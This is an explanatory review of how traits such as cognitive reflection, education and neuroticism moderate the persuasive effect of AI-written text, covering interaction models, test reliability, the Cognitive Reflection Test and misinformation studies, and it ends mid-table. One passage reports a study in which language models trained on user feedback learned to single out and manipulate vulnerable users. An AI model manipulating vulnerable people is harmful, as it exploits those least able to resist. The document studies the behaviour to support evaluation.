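# Cognitive reflection, education and personality as moderators in experiments on the persuasiveness of AI-written text

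## What does it mean to say that a text persuades some people more than others?

Experiments on AI persuasion measure whether text from a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, changes what people believe, support or do. Researchers have run them on political issues, vaccines, conspiracy theories and shopping. Most report the average effect across all participants as their main result. Many also record participants' characteristics, such as years of schooling, tendency to worry, or score on a short test of cognitive reflection (problems with a tempting wrong answer), so they can check whether the text persuaded some kinds of people more than others.

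### The basic experiment

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group reads an AI-written text, the other reads nothing or something unrelated, and both then answer the same question. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in politics, education, mood and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference.

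*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 8,221 American adults. The researchers took six articles that investigators had traced to covert propaganda campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles on the same topics. Each participant read articles on two randomly chosen topics. For the other four, they rated their agreement with the article's main claim without reading anything. One such claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Without an article, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% after a GPT-3 article, a difference of 19.1 percentage points, and 47.4% after the original human-written propaganda.

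Later studies often ask the question twice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, describe this as the typical approach, in which participants rate their agreement with a statement, interact with the AI, and rate their agreement again. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers gave their stance on a 0–100 scale before and after each of five paragraphs, one of which was on an unrelated topic such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Subtracting each person's first rating from their second usually makes the estimate more precise. Researchers still need a control group, because people's answers drift when they face the same question twice. The change in ratings after the off-topic paragraph measures that drift.

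The measured effect also depends on what the control group sees. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared a conversation with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a set of flip cards that were also slanted. On health topics, one version of the AI strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. The AI may still have influenced people, since it was compared with other persuasive material.

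### Treatment effect, moderator and interaction

A text's treatment effect is the difference between the answers people give after reading it and the answers the same people would have given without it. Nobody can observe both answers from one person at the same moment, so researchers use the control group's average in place of the missing answers. The basic experiment therefore estimates effects for groups rather than individuals.

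A moderator is a characteristic of participants across which the treatment effect differs. To look for one, researchers usually fit a model of this form:

Y = a + bT + cM + dTM

- Y is the outcome, here belief in a claim from 0 to 100.
- T is 1 for people who read the text and 0 for people who did not.
- M is the trait. In the simplest case it is 0 for low scorers and 1 for high scorers; it can also be a test score.
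- a is the average belief of low scorers who did not read the text.
- b is the treatment effect among low scorers.
- c is the gap between high and low scorers when neither group has read the text.
- d is the amount by which the treatment effect changes when M goes up by one.

The product TM equals 1 only for high scorers who read the text. The term dTM is the interaction, and d is the moderation. (Individual answers scatter around these averages, so a full version adds an error term.) To get the treatment effect at any level of the trait, subtract the prediction for T = 0 from the prediction for T = 1:

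(a + b + cM + dM) − (a + cM) = b + dM

The c cancels out, so in this model the initial difference between the two groups does not affect how much the text persuades them.

In this hypothetical example, a text argues for a claim. Among low scorers on a trait, belief in the claim is 50 without the text and 58 with it. Among high scorers, it is 40 without the text and 48 with it. The last row of the table changes only the high scorers' belief after reading.

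| Group | Without the text | With the text | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| High scorers, no moderation | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| High scorers, moderation | 40 | 43 | 3 |

In the original version a = 50, b = 8, c = −10 and d = 0. Low scorers believe the claim more, but the text moved both groups by 8 points, so the trait does not moderate the effect. Changing the 48 to 43 makes d −5 and leaves a, b and c unchanged. If half the sample are high scorers, the average effect falls from 8 to 5.5, which is not the effect in either group. The coefficient b is still 8 because, in a model with an interaction, it is the effect only for people with M = 0, though it is commonly misread as the average effect.

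### Believing more and being moved more

Suppose a researcher had surveyed only the people who read the text in the original version. Low scorers would be at 58 and high scorers at 48. This ten-point gap is c, which existed before anyone read the text, so it doesn't show that low scorers are easier to persuade. Without a control group or a first rating, the researcher couldn't tell c from d.

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock draws the same distinction with lines on a graph. Each group's line starts at its opinion without the information, and the slope shows the information's effect. Two groups' lines can start far apart and still be parallel. One of his examples is a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Among 860 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Republicans and Democrats who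 hadn't read the article differed by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 7. Reading it raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats.

Coppock calls these effects similar, although the Republican effect was twice the size. The standard errors (the typical chance error in each estimate) are 0.20 and 0.15, so the difference of 0.59 is about 2.4 times its own standard error, which is enough to count as moderation by the usual statistical test. Among 518 policy professionals the effects were 0.52 and 0.29, a difference well within chance. The disagreement is over what "the same" should mean. Coppock grants that effects are not exactly equal in every group, but argues that they are close enough for practical politics and that information does not move one side in the opposite direction. A study that sets out to find moderators has to decide how large a difference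 between groups would matter, because with enough participants almost any difference will be detectable.

Studies of AI-written text have found both similar effects across groups and differences between them. Goldstein and colleagues split their sample by demographics, partisanship, news consumption and time on social media, and found broadly similar effects across these groups. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning problems with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer. People who scored high on need for cognition, a self-reported liking for effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best. That looks like moderation, but participants completed the questionnaire after the conversations, which could have affected their answers.

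### Four outcomes that studies run together

So far, Y has stood for belief in one claim. Published studies use several other outcomes, and a trait that predicts one outcome does not necessarily predict another.

Belief in a single item is a person's rating of how true one headline or claim is, and it can be measured without a persuasive text. In the model, it concerns a and c. A finding that people with less education rate a false headline as more credible is of this kind. It doesn't show whether a new text would change their beliefs more than other people's.

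Discernment is how much more credible a person rates true items than false ones, so it measures how well they tell the two apart. Suppose one person rates true headlines at 70 on average and false ones at 40, while another rates them at 55 and 25. Both have a discernment of 30, and the second person believes false headlines less only because they are more doubtful about all headlines. For this sort of reason, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend that researchers who test remedies for misinformation measure discernment, which requires both true and false items.

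Belief change is the shift in a belief or attitude that a text causes. Only this outcome bears directly on whether a text persuades some people more than others, but the way researchers score it can create or remove a moderator. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped when someone who began on the opposite side of 50 from the AI's goal ended on the AI's side. Suppose the goal is above 50 and two groups each move up 8 points, one from 45 to 53 and the other from 30 to 38. Measuring the change in points shows no moderation, but counting flips makes it look as if the text persuaded only the first group.

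Willingness to share or act measures whether people will do something, such as pass a message on, sign a petition or give money. People may share what they don't believe, or believe something and do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). Fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but the second experiment, which tested eight persuasion strategies, showed no sign of one either.

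In exploratory analyses of the same data, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the cause, and the effects on behaviour among people who did. Prior support moderated the two outcomes in opposite directions, so which group appeared more susceptible would have depended on whether the study measured only attitudes or counted only signatures.

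Reviews have to combine these different outcomes. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The outcomes included compliance in a quiz, support for policies, stated intentions and ratings of how effective a vaccination message seemed. The average difference between AI and humans was close to zero, but chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between results, and the authors suspect that the mixture of outcomes accounts for some of the rest. Ratings of a message are the weakest of these measures. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* that a reader can find a message very persuasive without changing their mind.

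### Why evaluators of AI systems look for audience differences

Companies and public institutes now test AI models for their power to persuade or manipulate, and an average effect can mislead them. If a text moves 2% of its readers by 50 points and nobody else, the average effect is one point, which looks harmless. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained to earn approval from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable ones, even when these were only 2% of users, while treating everyone else properly. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. The psychologist Niall Bolger, in the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, cautions that one intervention can have strong effects in some people and reverse effects in others. Coppock's experiments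 suggest that reverse effects are rare for political information, but an average alone could not rule them out.

An average effect may also fail to hold for another audience. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, give the example of Opower, a company that sends households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. In 17 experiments on about 600,000 households, the reports cut energy use by an average of 2%. When the programme spread to about 8 million more households, the average effect was much smaller. The early communities had been richer and keener on saving energy, and had heated swimming pools they could turn down. The first estimate was sound for the households in the experiments, but people applied it to households unlike them.

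Akbulut and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in AI persuasion among 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They found that Indian participants differed from the other two groups in 22 of 24 comparisons, and they warn that results from one region may not carry over to another. The warning is sensible, but these comparisons pooled the experimental conditions. They measure how often people in each country changed their minds or took an action, and that rate can be high because people there respond more to any information, including flip cards. To test whether the AI itself had more effect in one country than another, we would need the difference between AI and cards within each country, and then the difference between those differences, which is d.

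## What do tests of cognitive reflection, education and neuroticism measure?

In the model above, M stands for a trait, but researchers enter a score: the number of puzzles someone solved, their answers to a personality questionnaire, or the highest qualification they reported. If the treatment effect changes with that score, the explanation could be anything that raises or lowers the score, including things other than the trait.

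### The cognitive reflection test

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) as a measure of the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. The test has three questions. The best known asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball.

Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Call the price of the ball x. The bat costs x + 1.00, so:

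x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The other two problems also have a tempting wrong answer. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, each machine takes 5 minutes to make a widget, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47. The tempting answer is day 24. Each correct answer earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 3.

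Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answers are tempting. These answers were far more common than any other error. Some people who got the first problem right had written 10 cents and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents and written 10. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Among 3,428 people, mostly students, the average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third scored 0 and 17% scored 3.

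A test with only four possible scores sorts people coarsely, so researchers have written longer ones. A common version adds four new problems to the original three. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* (Borukhson, Lorenz-Spreen and Ragni, 2022) reanalysed three datasets in which people had judged true and false headlines. In all three, a person's cognitive reflection score was the share of six or seven such problems they solved.

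Other versions reduce the arithmetic. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, collected four trick questions as the CRT-2. In one, a farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die, and the participant must say how many are left (8, though 7 is tempting). Sirota, Dewberry and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring cognitive reflection without maths*, introduced a ten-item verbal CRT that needs no maths. One question is whether it would be ethical for a man to marry the sister of his widow. The tempting answer is no, but a man who has a widow is dead and cannot marry anyone.

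### Reflection, arithmetic or intelligence?

A person can fail the bat-and-ball problem by accepting the tempting answer, 10 cents, or by doubting it and then getting the algebra wrong. Ordinary scoring counts both simply as wrong. In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) scored reflection and calculation separately. Their reflection score was the share of answers that were not the tempting one, whether right or wrong. Their calculation score was the share of those non-tempting answers that were correct. Someone who gives two tempting answers, two correct ones and one other error would score 3/5 for reflection and 2/3 for calculation.

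In two studies, the first with 1,413 Americans, numerical ability accounted for the CRT's power to predict good decisions, and reflection added nothing. The reflection score was very noisy, which put it at a disadvantage, but a model that allowed for measurement error gave similar results. A better objection is that the outcomes included giving consistent probabilities for future events and choosing between sums of money, where skill with numbers should help anyway. Pennycook and Ross (2016) disputed the conclusion in a reply with the same title as the original paper, *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*. According to Sirota and colleagues, they argued that CRT scores also predict religious belief, which numerical ability cannot fully explain.

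Tests of cognitive reflection may also measure general intelligence. In *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) pooled earlier studies and found that intelligence and numerical ability together explained 69% of the variation in cognitive reflection. They found no evidence of a separate reflection factor, and the results were similar for verbal and numerical tests. A cognitive reflection test without arithmetic may therefore still be a test of intelligence.

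Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) report the most direct test of the maths explanation in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*. The team disagreed about that explanation, and included Frederick and two researchers who had argued that the CRT was just a maths test. They gave 4,407 people an eight-item CRT and eight maths problems of similar difficulty but without a tempting wrong answer. The two scores correlated at .75. The CRT explained 20% less of the variation in numeracy than the maths test did, but 38% more of the variation in answers to trick questions without maths, 30% more in choices about risk and delay, and 16% more in beliefs about evolution, religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense.

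These percentages are relative. Based on the published coefficients, the CRT explained about 17% of the variation in beliefs and the maths test about 15%. The CRT's advantage is therefore small for beliefs, which are the outcome closest to those in misinformation research.

Meyer and colleagues also told participants which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. Participants no longer had to notice their errors, but they still had to do the maths. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. The corrected scores predicted numeracy better than the original scores did, but they were worse at predicting risk and delay choices and performance on the non-mathematical trick questions. We would expect this pattern if the first attempt had measured reflection. But overall, the second attempt made no difference to how well the scores predicted beliefs. A further analysis attributed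 the CRT's link with beliefs to reflection rather than maths, though it relied heavily on statistical corrections for measurement error.

A think-aloud study gives some support to the view that the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures reflection. Byrd and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, had 201 people think aloud during the verbal CRT. Most correct answers involved reflection and most tempting wrong answers did not, though there were exceptions to both patterns.

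The CRT probably measures some willingness to stop and check, along with a good deal of mathematical ability and intelligence. If a study finds a smaller treatment effect among high scorers, researchers cannot attribute the difference to reflection unless they also measured mathematical ability and intelligence. The maths test must also measure mathematical ability well, because adjusting for a poor measure removes only part of its influence on the CRT score.

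### Participants who have seen the problems before

The bat-and-ball problem has appeared in bestselling books, newspapers and psychology courses. Thomson and Oppenheimer surveyed 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In a sample open to all well-rated workers, 62.6% were familiar with at least one of the original problems, compared with 94.0% in a sample limited to workers with a special certification. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found a lower rate elsewhere, with 44% of 2,272 people having seen such tasks before.

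People who remember seeing the problems on the cognitive reflection test before score higher. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (Haigh, 2016) reports that, in a sample of 142 online volunteers, those who had seen at least one problem averaged 2.36 and the rest averaged 1.48. This suggests that practice inflates the scores.

*The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) used records rather than participants' memories to measure how repeated exposure affects scores. It followed 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took the test up to 25 times. Each additional exposure raised the score by only 0.024 problems, whereas self-reports implied a gain of 0.829. Returning workers who said they had seen none of the three problems averaged 1.10 correct, compared with 1.97 for those who remembered all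 three, although both groups had seen them all. People who are good at the problems are also better at remembering them, so the gap between participants who report having seen the problems and those who don't is mostly not an effect of practice.

Scores on the cognitive reflection test (CRT) also seem to remain valid when people have seen the test before. Bialek and Pennycook (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, used six samples with almost 2,500 participants to compare how well the CRT predicted other measures among people who did and did not report having seen it. Three of the 23 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in all three the CRT predicted better among those who reported having seen it. Too few participants had seen the test many times to tell whether it remains as predictive after many exposures. These studies also don't cover participants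 who now give the problems to a chatbot.

This complicates the common precaution of excluding questions that participants have seen before. In *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning* (2026), participants answered six trick questions mixed with four ordinary ones and reported whether they had seen each before. The researchers then scored only the unfamiliar ones. If good solvers are more likely to remember questions they have seen, this removes more right answers than wrong ones. Using little-known problems avoids this, at least until they become well known.

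### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a test score that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of .70, the other 30% is measurement error, such as lucky guesses, misread questions and lapses of attention. One way to estimate it is to give the same test twice and correlate the scores. A quicker way is Cronbach's alpha, which uses the correlations between items in one sitting. For k items with an average correlation of r and similar spread, it is:

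alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Thomson and Oppenheimer's sample of 143 students, the three original CRT problems had an average correlation of about .35 with each other. The formula gives 1.05 / 1.70 = .62, which matches the alpha they report. Ten problems with the same average correlation would have an alpha of .84. Errors on different problems partly cancel out, so a longer test is more reliable even if its individual questions are no better.

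Bialek and Pennycook found alphas from .53 to .76 for the three-item test. Sirota and colleagues found alphas from .71 to .78 for the seven-item version and from .80 to .88 for the ten-item verbal one. When 155 people retook the seven-item and verbal tests after two weeks, their first and second scores correlated at .83 and .82, respectively. The four-item CRT-2 had an alpha of only .51.

Random measurement error in a moderator makes a real interaction look smaller. Suppose a text's treatment effect falls by 5 points for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) that the true trait rises. The estimated fall per standard deviation of the measured trait will then be about 5 points times the square root of the measure's reliability, which is 3.9 points at a reliability of .62 and 4.5 points at .82. A smaller interaction takes more participants to detect.

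The same arithmetic can show whether two tests measure the same thing. In one of Sirota and colleagues' samples, the verbal and seven-item numerical CRTs correlated at .41. Dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, .80 and .71, gives an estimate without the noise:

.41 / √(.80 × .71) = .54

Two tests of one trait should have a correlation much closer to 1. The verbal test was less closely related to numeracy than the other test was (.36 against .51) and, across the studies, showed no gap between men and women, so the maths it was designed to remove probably explains some of the disagreement. A moderating effect found with one version may still not appear with the other.

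### Need for cognition

Researchers measure need for cognition, or liking for effortful thinking, by asking participants to rate themselves on statements such as "I prefer complex problems over simple ones". This doesn't test whether participants think hard in practice. They can also choose the more flattering answer, whereas they can only get a high CRT score by solving the problems.

Frederick found a correlation of .22 between scores on the cognitive reflection test and need for cognition among 944 people, which means the scores share about 5% of their variation. Thomson and Oppenheimer found .20, or .28 after correcting for measurement error. Correlations in other samples range from .34 among undergraduates, in data that Bialek and Pennycook reanalysed, to .10 in Sirota and colleagues' study, which used a short need-for-cognition scale with a reliability of .68.

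*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) also reports no correlation between the CRT and self-rated diligence, perfectionism or prudence, although in theory these traits should be close to reflection. In the previous section, Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition resisted an AI advisor best. Because self-reports can diverge from the CRT, that result gives little reason to expect the same of people with high CRT scores.

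### A worked case: the Talk2AI dataset

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, published conversations between 770 Italian adults and four AI models. Each person had a ten-turn conversation once a week for four weeks, always with the same model and about the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). Before each conversation they answered 24 questionnaire items: eight on trust in language models, six on need for cognition and ten on the Big Five. After each conversation they rated how much it had changed their opinion. There was no control group, so these ratings can't give a treatment effect. The dataset is more useful here as an example of what happens when researchers measure several traits briefly.

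The six need-for-cognition items are a short version of a longer scale. Carrillo and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, to check whether the items could be added up into one score. They explored the structure in 368 participants and tested it in the other 402. A one-factor model fitted poorly, and a two-factor model fitted well. Four items formed a factor with a reliability of .855, and the other two formed a factor with a reliability of .683.

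Carrillo and colleagues interpret the larger factor as motivation for cognitive tasks and the smaller one as "diligence", or persistence in mental discipline. The two diligence items are "Thinking is not my idea of fun" and a preference for tasks that need little thought. Neither mentions persistence, and they are the only two items in the scale where agreeing means a low need for cognition. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others miss a "not", and either habit would make answers to these two items correlate. The data checks removed people who gave the same answer to all 24 items, but someone who carelessly mixed fours and fives would have passed. The wording seems at least as good an explanation for the smaller factor as a second trait.

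The reliability is low mostly because the factor has only two items. Under the alpha formula, a reliability of .683 means the two items correlate at about .52, and four items with that correlation would reach .81. The .683 may be too high, because Carrillo and colleagues used a version of alpha for ordered categories, which usually gives higher values than the ordinary one. If a later study finds that the four-item factor moderates persuasion and the two-item factor doesn't, some of that difference could be noise.

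The sample also shrank, from 2,644 people who registered to 814 who finished all four conversations and 770 (29%) who passed the final checks. Each session required an opening message of at least 50 words and a closing comment of another 50, so people who dislike thinking or writing had good reason to leave. The public files contain only the 770, so other researchers cannot check whether the rest were different.

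Selective dropout can lower a test's reliability even when the questions stay the same. Suppose that at registration, real differences in need for cognition account for 7 units of variance and error accounts for 3, so reliability is .70. If many low scorers leave and the real differences shrink to 4 units while error stays at 3, reliability falls to 4/7, or .57. Because reliability depends on who takes the test, researchers should calculate it for their own sample rather than rely on a published figure.

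### The Big Five and neuroticism

The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists assume everyone falls somewhere on a scale for each trait, and usually measure it by asking people to rate how well statements describe them. People high in neuroticism often feel anxious, worried or upset, while people low in it are calm under pressure, which is why some questionnaires reverse the scale and call it emotional stability.

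Neuroticism is a lasting tendency rather than a mood. One of the headline datasets that Borukhson and colleagues reanalysed included 20 mood questions about how afraid, nervous, inspired or alert participants felt. Someone low in neuroticism can still be nervous on the day of a study, so a result for one measure may not apply to the other.

Full personality inventories have dozens of items. Talk2AI used a ten-item version from 2007, with two items per trait. Its neuroticism items are "I am a relaxed person who handles stress well" and "I am a person who gets agitated easily". Shortening a scale this much makes it less reliable. If neuroticism items correlate at .40 on average, eight of them have a Cronbach's alpha of .84 and two have an alpha of .57. An interaction of 5 points per standard deviation of the true trait would then be estimated at about 4.6 points with eight items and 3.8 with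 two.

Using only two items also leaves out parts of the trait. The neuroticism items ask about stress and agitation, but not worry, sadness or insecurity. A text that persuades people by worrying them might work better on people who worry a lot, and this score could miss that effect. The openness items similarly cover artistic interests and imagination, but not curiosity about ideas. Test designers can cover more of a trait by choosing two different items, but such items correlate less, which lowers alpha further. If the two items correlated at .25, alpha would be .40. For very short scales, giving the same people the same questions twice is a fairer test of reliability.

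Carrillo and colleagues checked that their trust and need for cognition scales behaved consistently over the four weeks, and they advise users to work with the factor scores they supply for both. For the Big Five they supply only the raw answers and report no reliability. Participants answered the same ten items four times, so users can partly fill this gap by correlating the neuroticism scores from the first two weeks to estimate how stable they are. The dataset's key codes both neuroticism items towards emotional stability, so an analyst who labels the total "neuroticism" would report every interaction with the wrong sign.

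### Education

Level of schooling is quick to record and most people know theirs, but it is correlated with many other traits. People with more education have had more practice with arguments and know more facts. On average they also did better on tests before starting university, come from richer families, earn more and, in countries where universities have expanded, are younger. If a text persuades graduates less, any of these could be the reason.

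Education is a weak substitute for measuring cognitive reflection. Highest qualification was the best predictor of Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores in Stieger and Reips's sample, yet it explained only 4.62% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about .21. Scores can differ widely among people with the same qualification. Frederick's respondents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18 on the CRT and those at the University of Toledo averaged 0.57, although most of them would report the same level of education on a survey.

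Comparing education levels across countries is even harder. An Italian bachelor's degree normally takes three years and an American one four. American surveys often include a "some college" category for people who enrolled but didn't finish, which many European surveys lack. Sirota and colleagues report that 36% of one British sample had finished high school, but in Britain that might mean exams taken at 16 or at 18. Measuring education in years avoids these labels, but a repeated year then counts as extra education, and a year of vocational training counts the same as a year of university.

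The coding of an education variable can be misleading, as it is in Talk2AI. The codes there run from 1 for primary school to 7 for a doctorate, with 5 for a master's degree and 6 for a "single-cycle" master's, the long Italian degree that students of medicine or law enter straight from school. The variable is named after the European Qualifications Framework, an eight-level scale for comparing qualifications between countries, but that framework places both kinds of master's at level 7. If the codes are analysed as equal steps, a law graduate ranks above someone with an ordinary master's by as much as a bachelor's degree ranks above secondary school. Grouping the codes into a few broad levels avoids this.

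### The measures compared

The times for the three-item CRT and the ten-item Big Five come from their developers, and the other times are rough estimates based on the number of items. Reliabilities are alphas unless the table gives a retest figure.

| Measure | What it captures | Items | Time | Reliability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CRT | Resisting a tempting answer, mixed with maths and intelligence | 3 | 1–2 minutes | .53–.76 | Only four possible scores, and many people know the problems |
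| Seven-item CRT | As above | 7 | 2–5 minutes | .71–.78; retest .83 | Still depends on maths |
| CRT-2 | Resisting a tempting answer, with less maths | 4 | 1–3 minutes | .51 | Too noisy to use alone |
| Verbal CRT | Resisting a tempting answer, without calculation | 10 | 3–7 minutes | .80–.88; retest .82 | Only moderate agreement with the numerical CRT |
| Need for cognition, long form | Self-reported liking for effortful thinking | 18 | About 2 minutes | .85 | No check on behaviour |
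| Need for cognition, short form in Talk2AI | As above | 6 | Under 1 minute | .855 for four items, .683 for two | Splits into two factors, possibly because of wording |
| Neuroticism in the ten-item Big Five | Self-reported stress and agitation | 2 | 1 minute for all ten items | Not given in Talk2AI; .57 if the items correlate at .40 | Noisy, and leaves out worry and sadness |
| Education | Schooling, along with ability, family background, income and age | 1 | A few seconds | No alpha for a single question | Many possible explanations, and categories differ between countries |

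## Which traits predict belief in false news, and does it matter whether AI wrote it?

Most of the evidence on these traits comes from misinformation research. In a typical study, participants rate the accuracy of true and false headlines, often laid out like Facebook posts. They also take a test of cognitive reflection or fill in a questionnaire, and the researchers check whether their scores correlate with their accuracy ratings. These studies don't usually try to persuade participants of anything.

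### Reflection and false headlines

*Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) reports two studies of this kind, run on Mechanical Turk in 2017. In the first, 802 people rated 15 true and 15 false headlines on a four-point scale. A third of the headlines suited Democrats, a third suited Republicans and the rest were not political. In the second, 2,644 people rated 12 true and 12 false headlines, all of them political.

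People who solved more problems on the cognitive reflection test (CRT) were better at telling true headlines from false ones. CRT scores and discernment correlated at .27 in the first study and .22 in the second, so reflection accounted for 5–7% of the variation in discernment. Adjusting for age, gender, education and conservatism lowered the correlations slightly, to .22 and .19. In the second study, nearly all of the link came from the false headlines, which high scorers rated as less accurate. They rated the true headlines about the same as everyone else did.

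Pennycook and Rand tested two other possible explanations for the link between CRT scores and discernment. One was that high scorers follow the news more closely and remember which stories were true. When the researchers dropped headlines that participants had already seen, the correlation in the first study was still .24. The other was that high scorers look at where a story came from. In *Who falls for fake news?* (2020), Pennycook and Rand removed the website's name from the headlines for half of 402 participants, and this made no difference to the link.

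The 2020 paper also reports that people who believed more false headlines tended to find deep meaning in randomly generated strings of buzzwords, and to say they had heard of historical figures whom the researchers had made up. Pennycook and Rand suspect that all three tendencies come from a single habit of accepting claims without questioning them. The third of the paper's three surveys reuses data from the 2019 paper, so its results on reflection are not new evidence.

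In a third analysis for the 2019 paper, Pennycook and Rand calculated how strongly CRT scores correlated with belief in each of 44 political headlines, separately for supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Other people had already rated how likely each headline was to be true. High scorers believed implausible headlines less than low scorers did, and believed plausible ones more.

High scorers seem to be better at judging plausibility, which helps them spot false news because so much of it is far-fetched. In one false headline, for example, a Pennsylvania court granted the authority to remove Trump from office. The advantage should shrink when a false story is believable, and could reverse. A language model can be told to make a story believable, so a correlation found with viral hoaxes may not hold for AI-written text.

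The link with sharing was weaker. High scorers were less willing to share both false and true headlines. In the second study, CRT scores were almost unrelated to how well people's sharing choices separated true headlines from false ones, except when Clinton supporters judged pro-Democrat headlines, where the correlation was still only .11.

### Does reflection serve political loyalty?

The psychologist Dan Kahan has proposed nearly the opposite, that people who are good at reasoning use it to defend what their own side believes, so reflection makes partisans more polarised. Studies of opinions about climate change and gun control had found this pattern. If it also holds for false news, people who score high on tests of reflection should be more likely than low scorers to believe a false headline that favours their party.

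Pennycook and Rand found no sign that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were more likely to believe false headlines that favoured their own side. Among Clinton supporters, CRT scores correlated at −.25 and −.20 with belief in false pro-Democrat headlines in the two studies, meaning that higher scorers tended to believe them less. Among Trump supporters, the correlations with belief in false pro-Republican headlines were −.08, which could be due to chance, and −.14. Participants were also better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines favoured their own side.

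That last result is weaker evidence against Kahan than it looks. Loyalty could lead someone to believe friendly headlines more whether they are true or false, and this would leave discernment unchanged. To separate the two, researchers use signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and F the share of false headlines that they call true. Then:

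discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose Ann calls 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones true. Her d′ is 1 and her c is −0.5. Ben calls 50% of true headlines and 16% of false ones true. His d′ is also 1, but his c is 0.5. They are equally good at telling true from false, but Ben has a higher threshold for calling a headline true. Political loyalty would show up as a lower threshold for headlines that favor the reader's side than for headlines that attack it.

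Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, applied this method to the raw data from 31 American experiments, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements. On average, people were right 68% of the time and discernment was 1.19. The table gives the main estimates from a single model, with 95% credible intervals (ranges with a 95% probability of containing the effect, if the model is right). In the last column, a positive number means a greater tendency to call headlines true, so the sign is the reverse of c above.

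| Characteristic | Discernment | Tendency to call headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| Education | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Age | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.14) |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 (−0.51 to −0.32) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.17) |
| Headline favours own party | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |
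| Reflection × headline favours own party | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24) |

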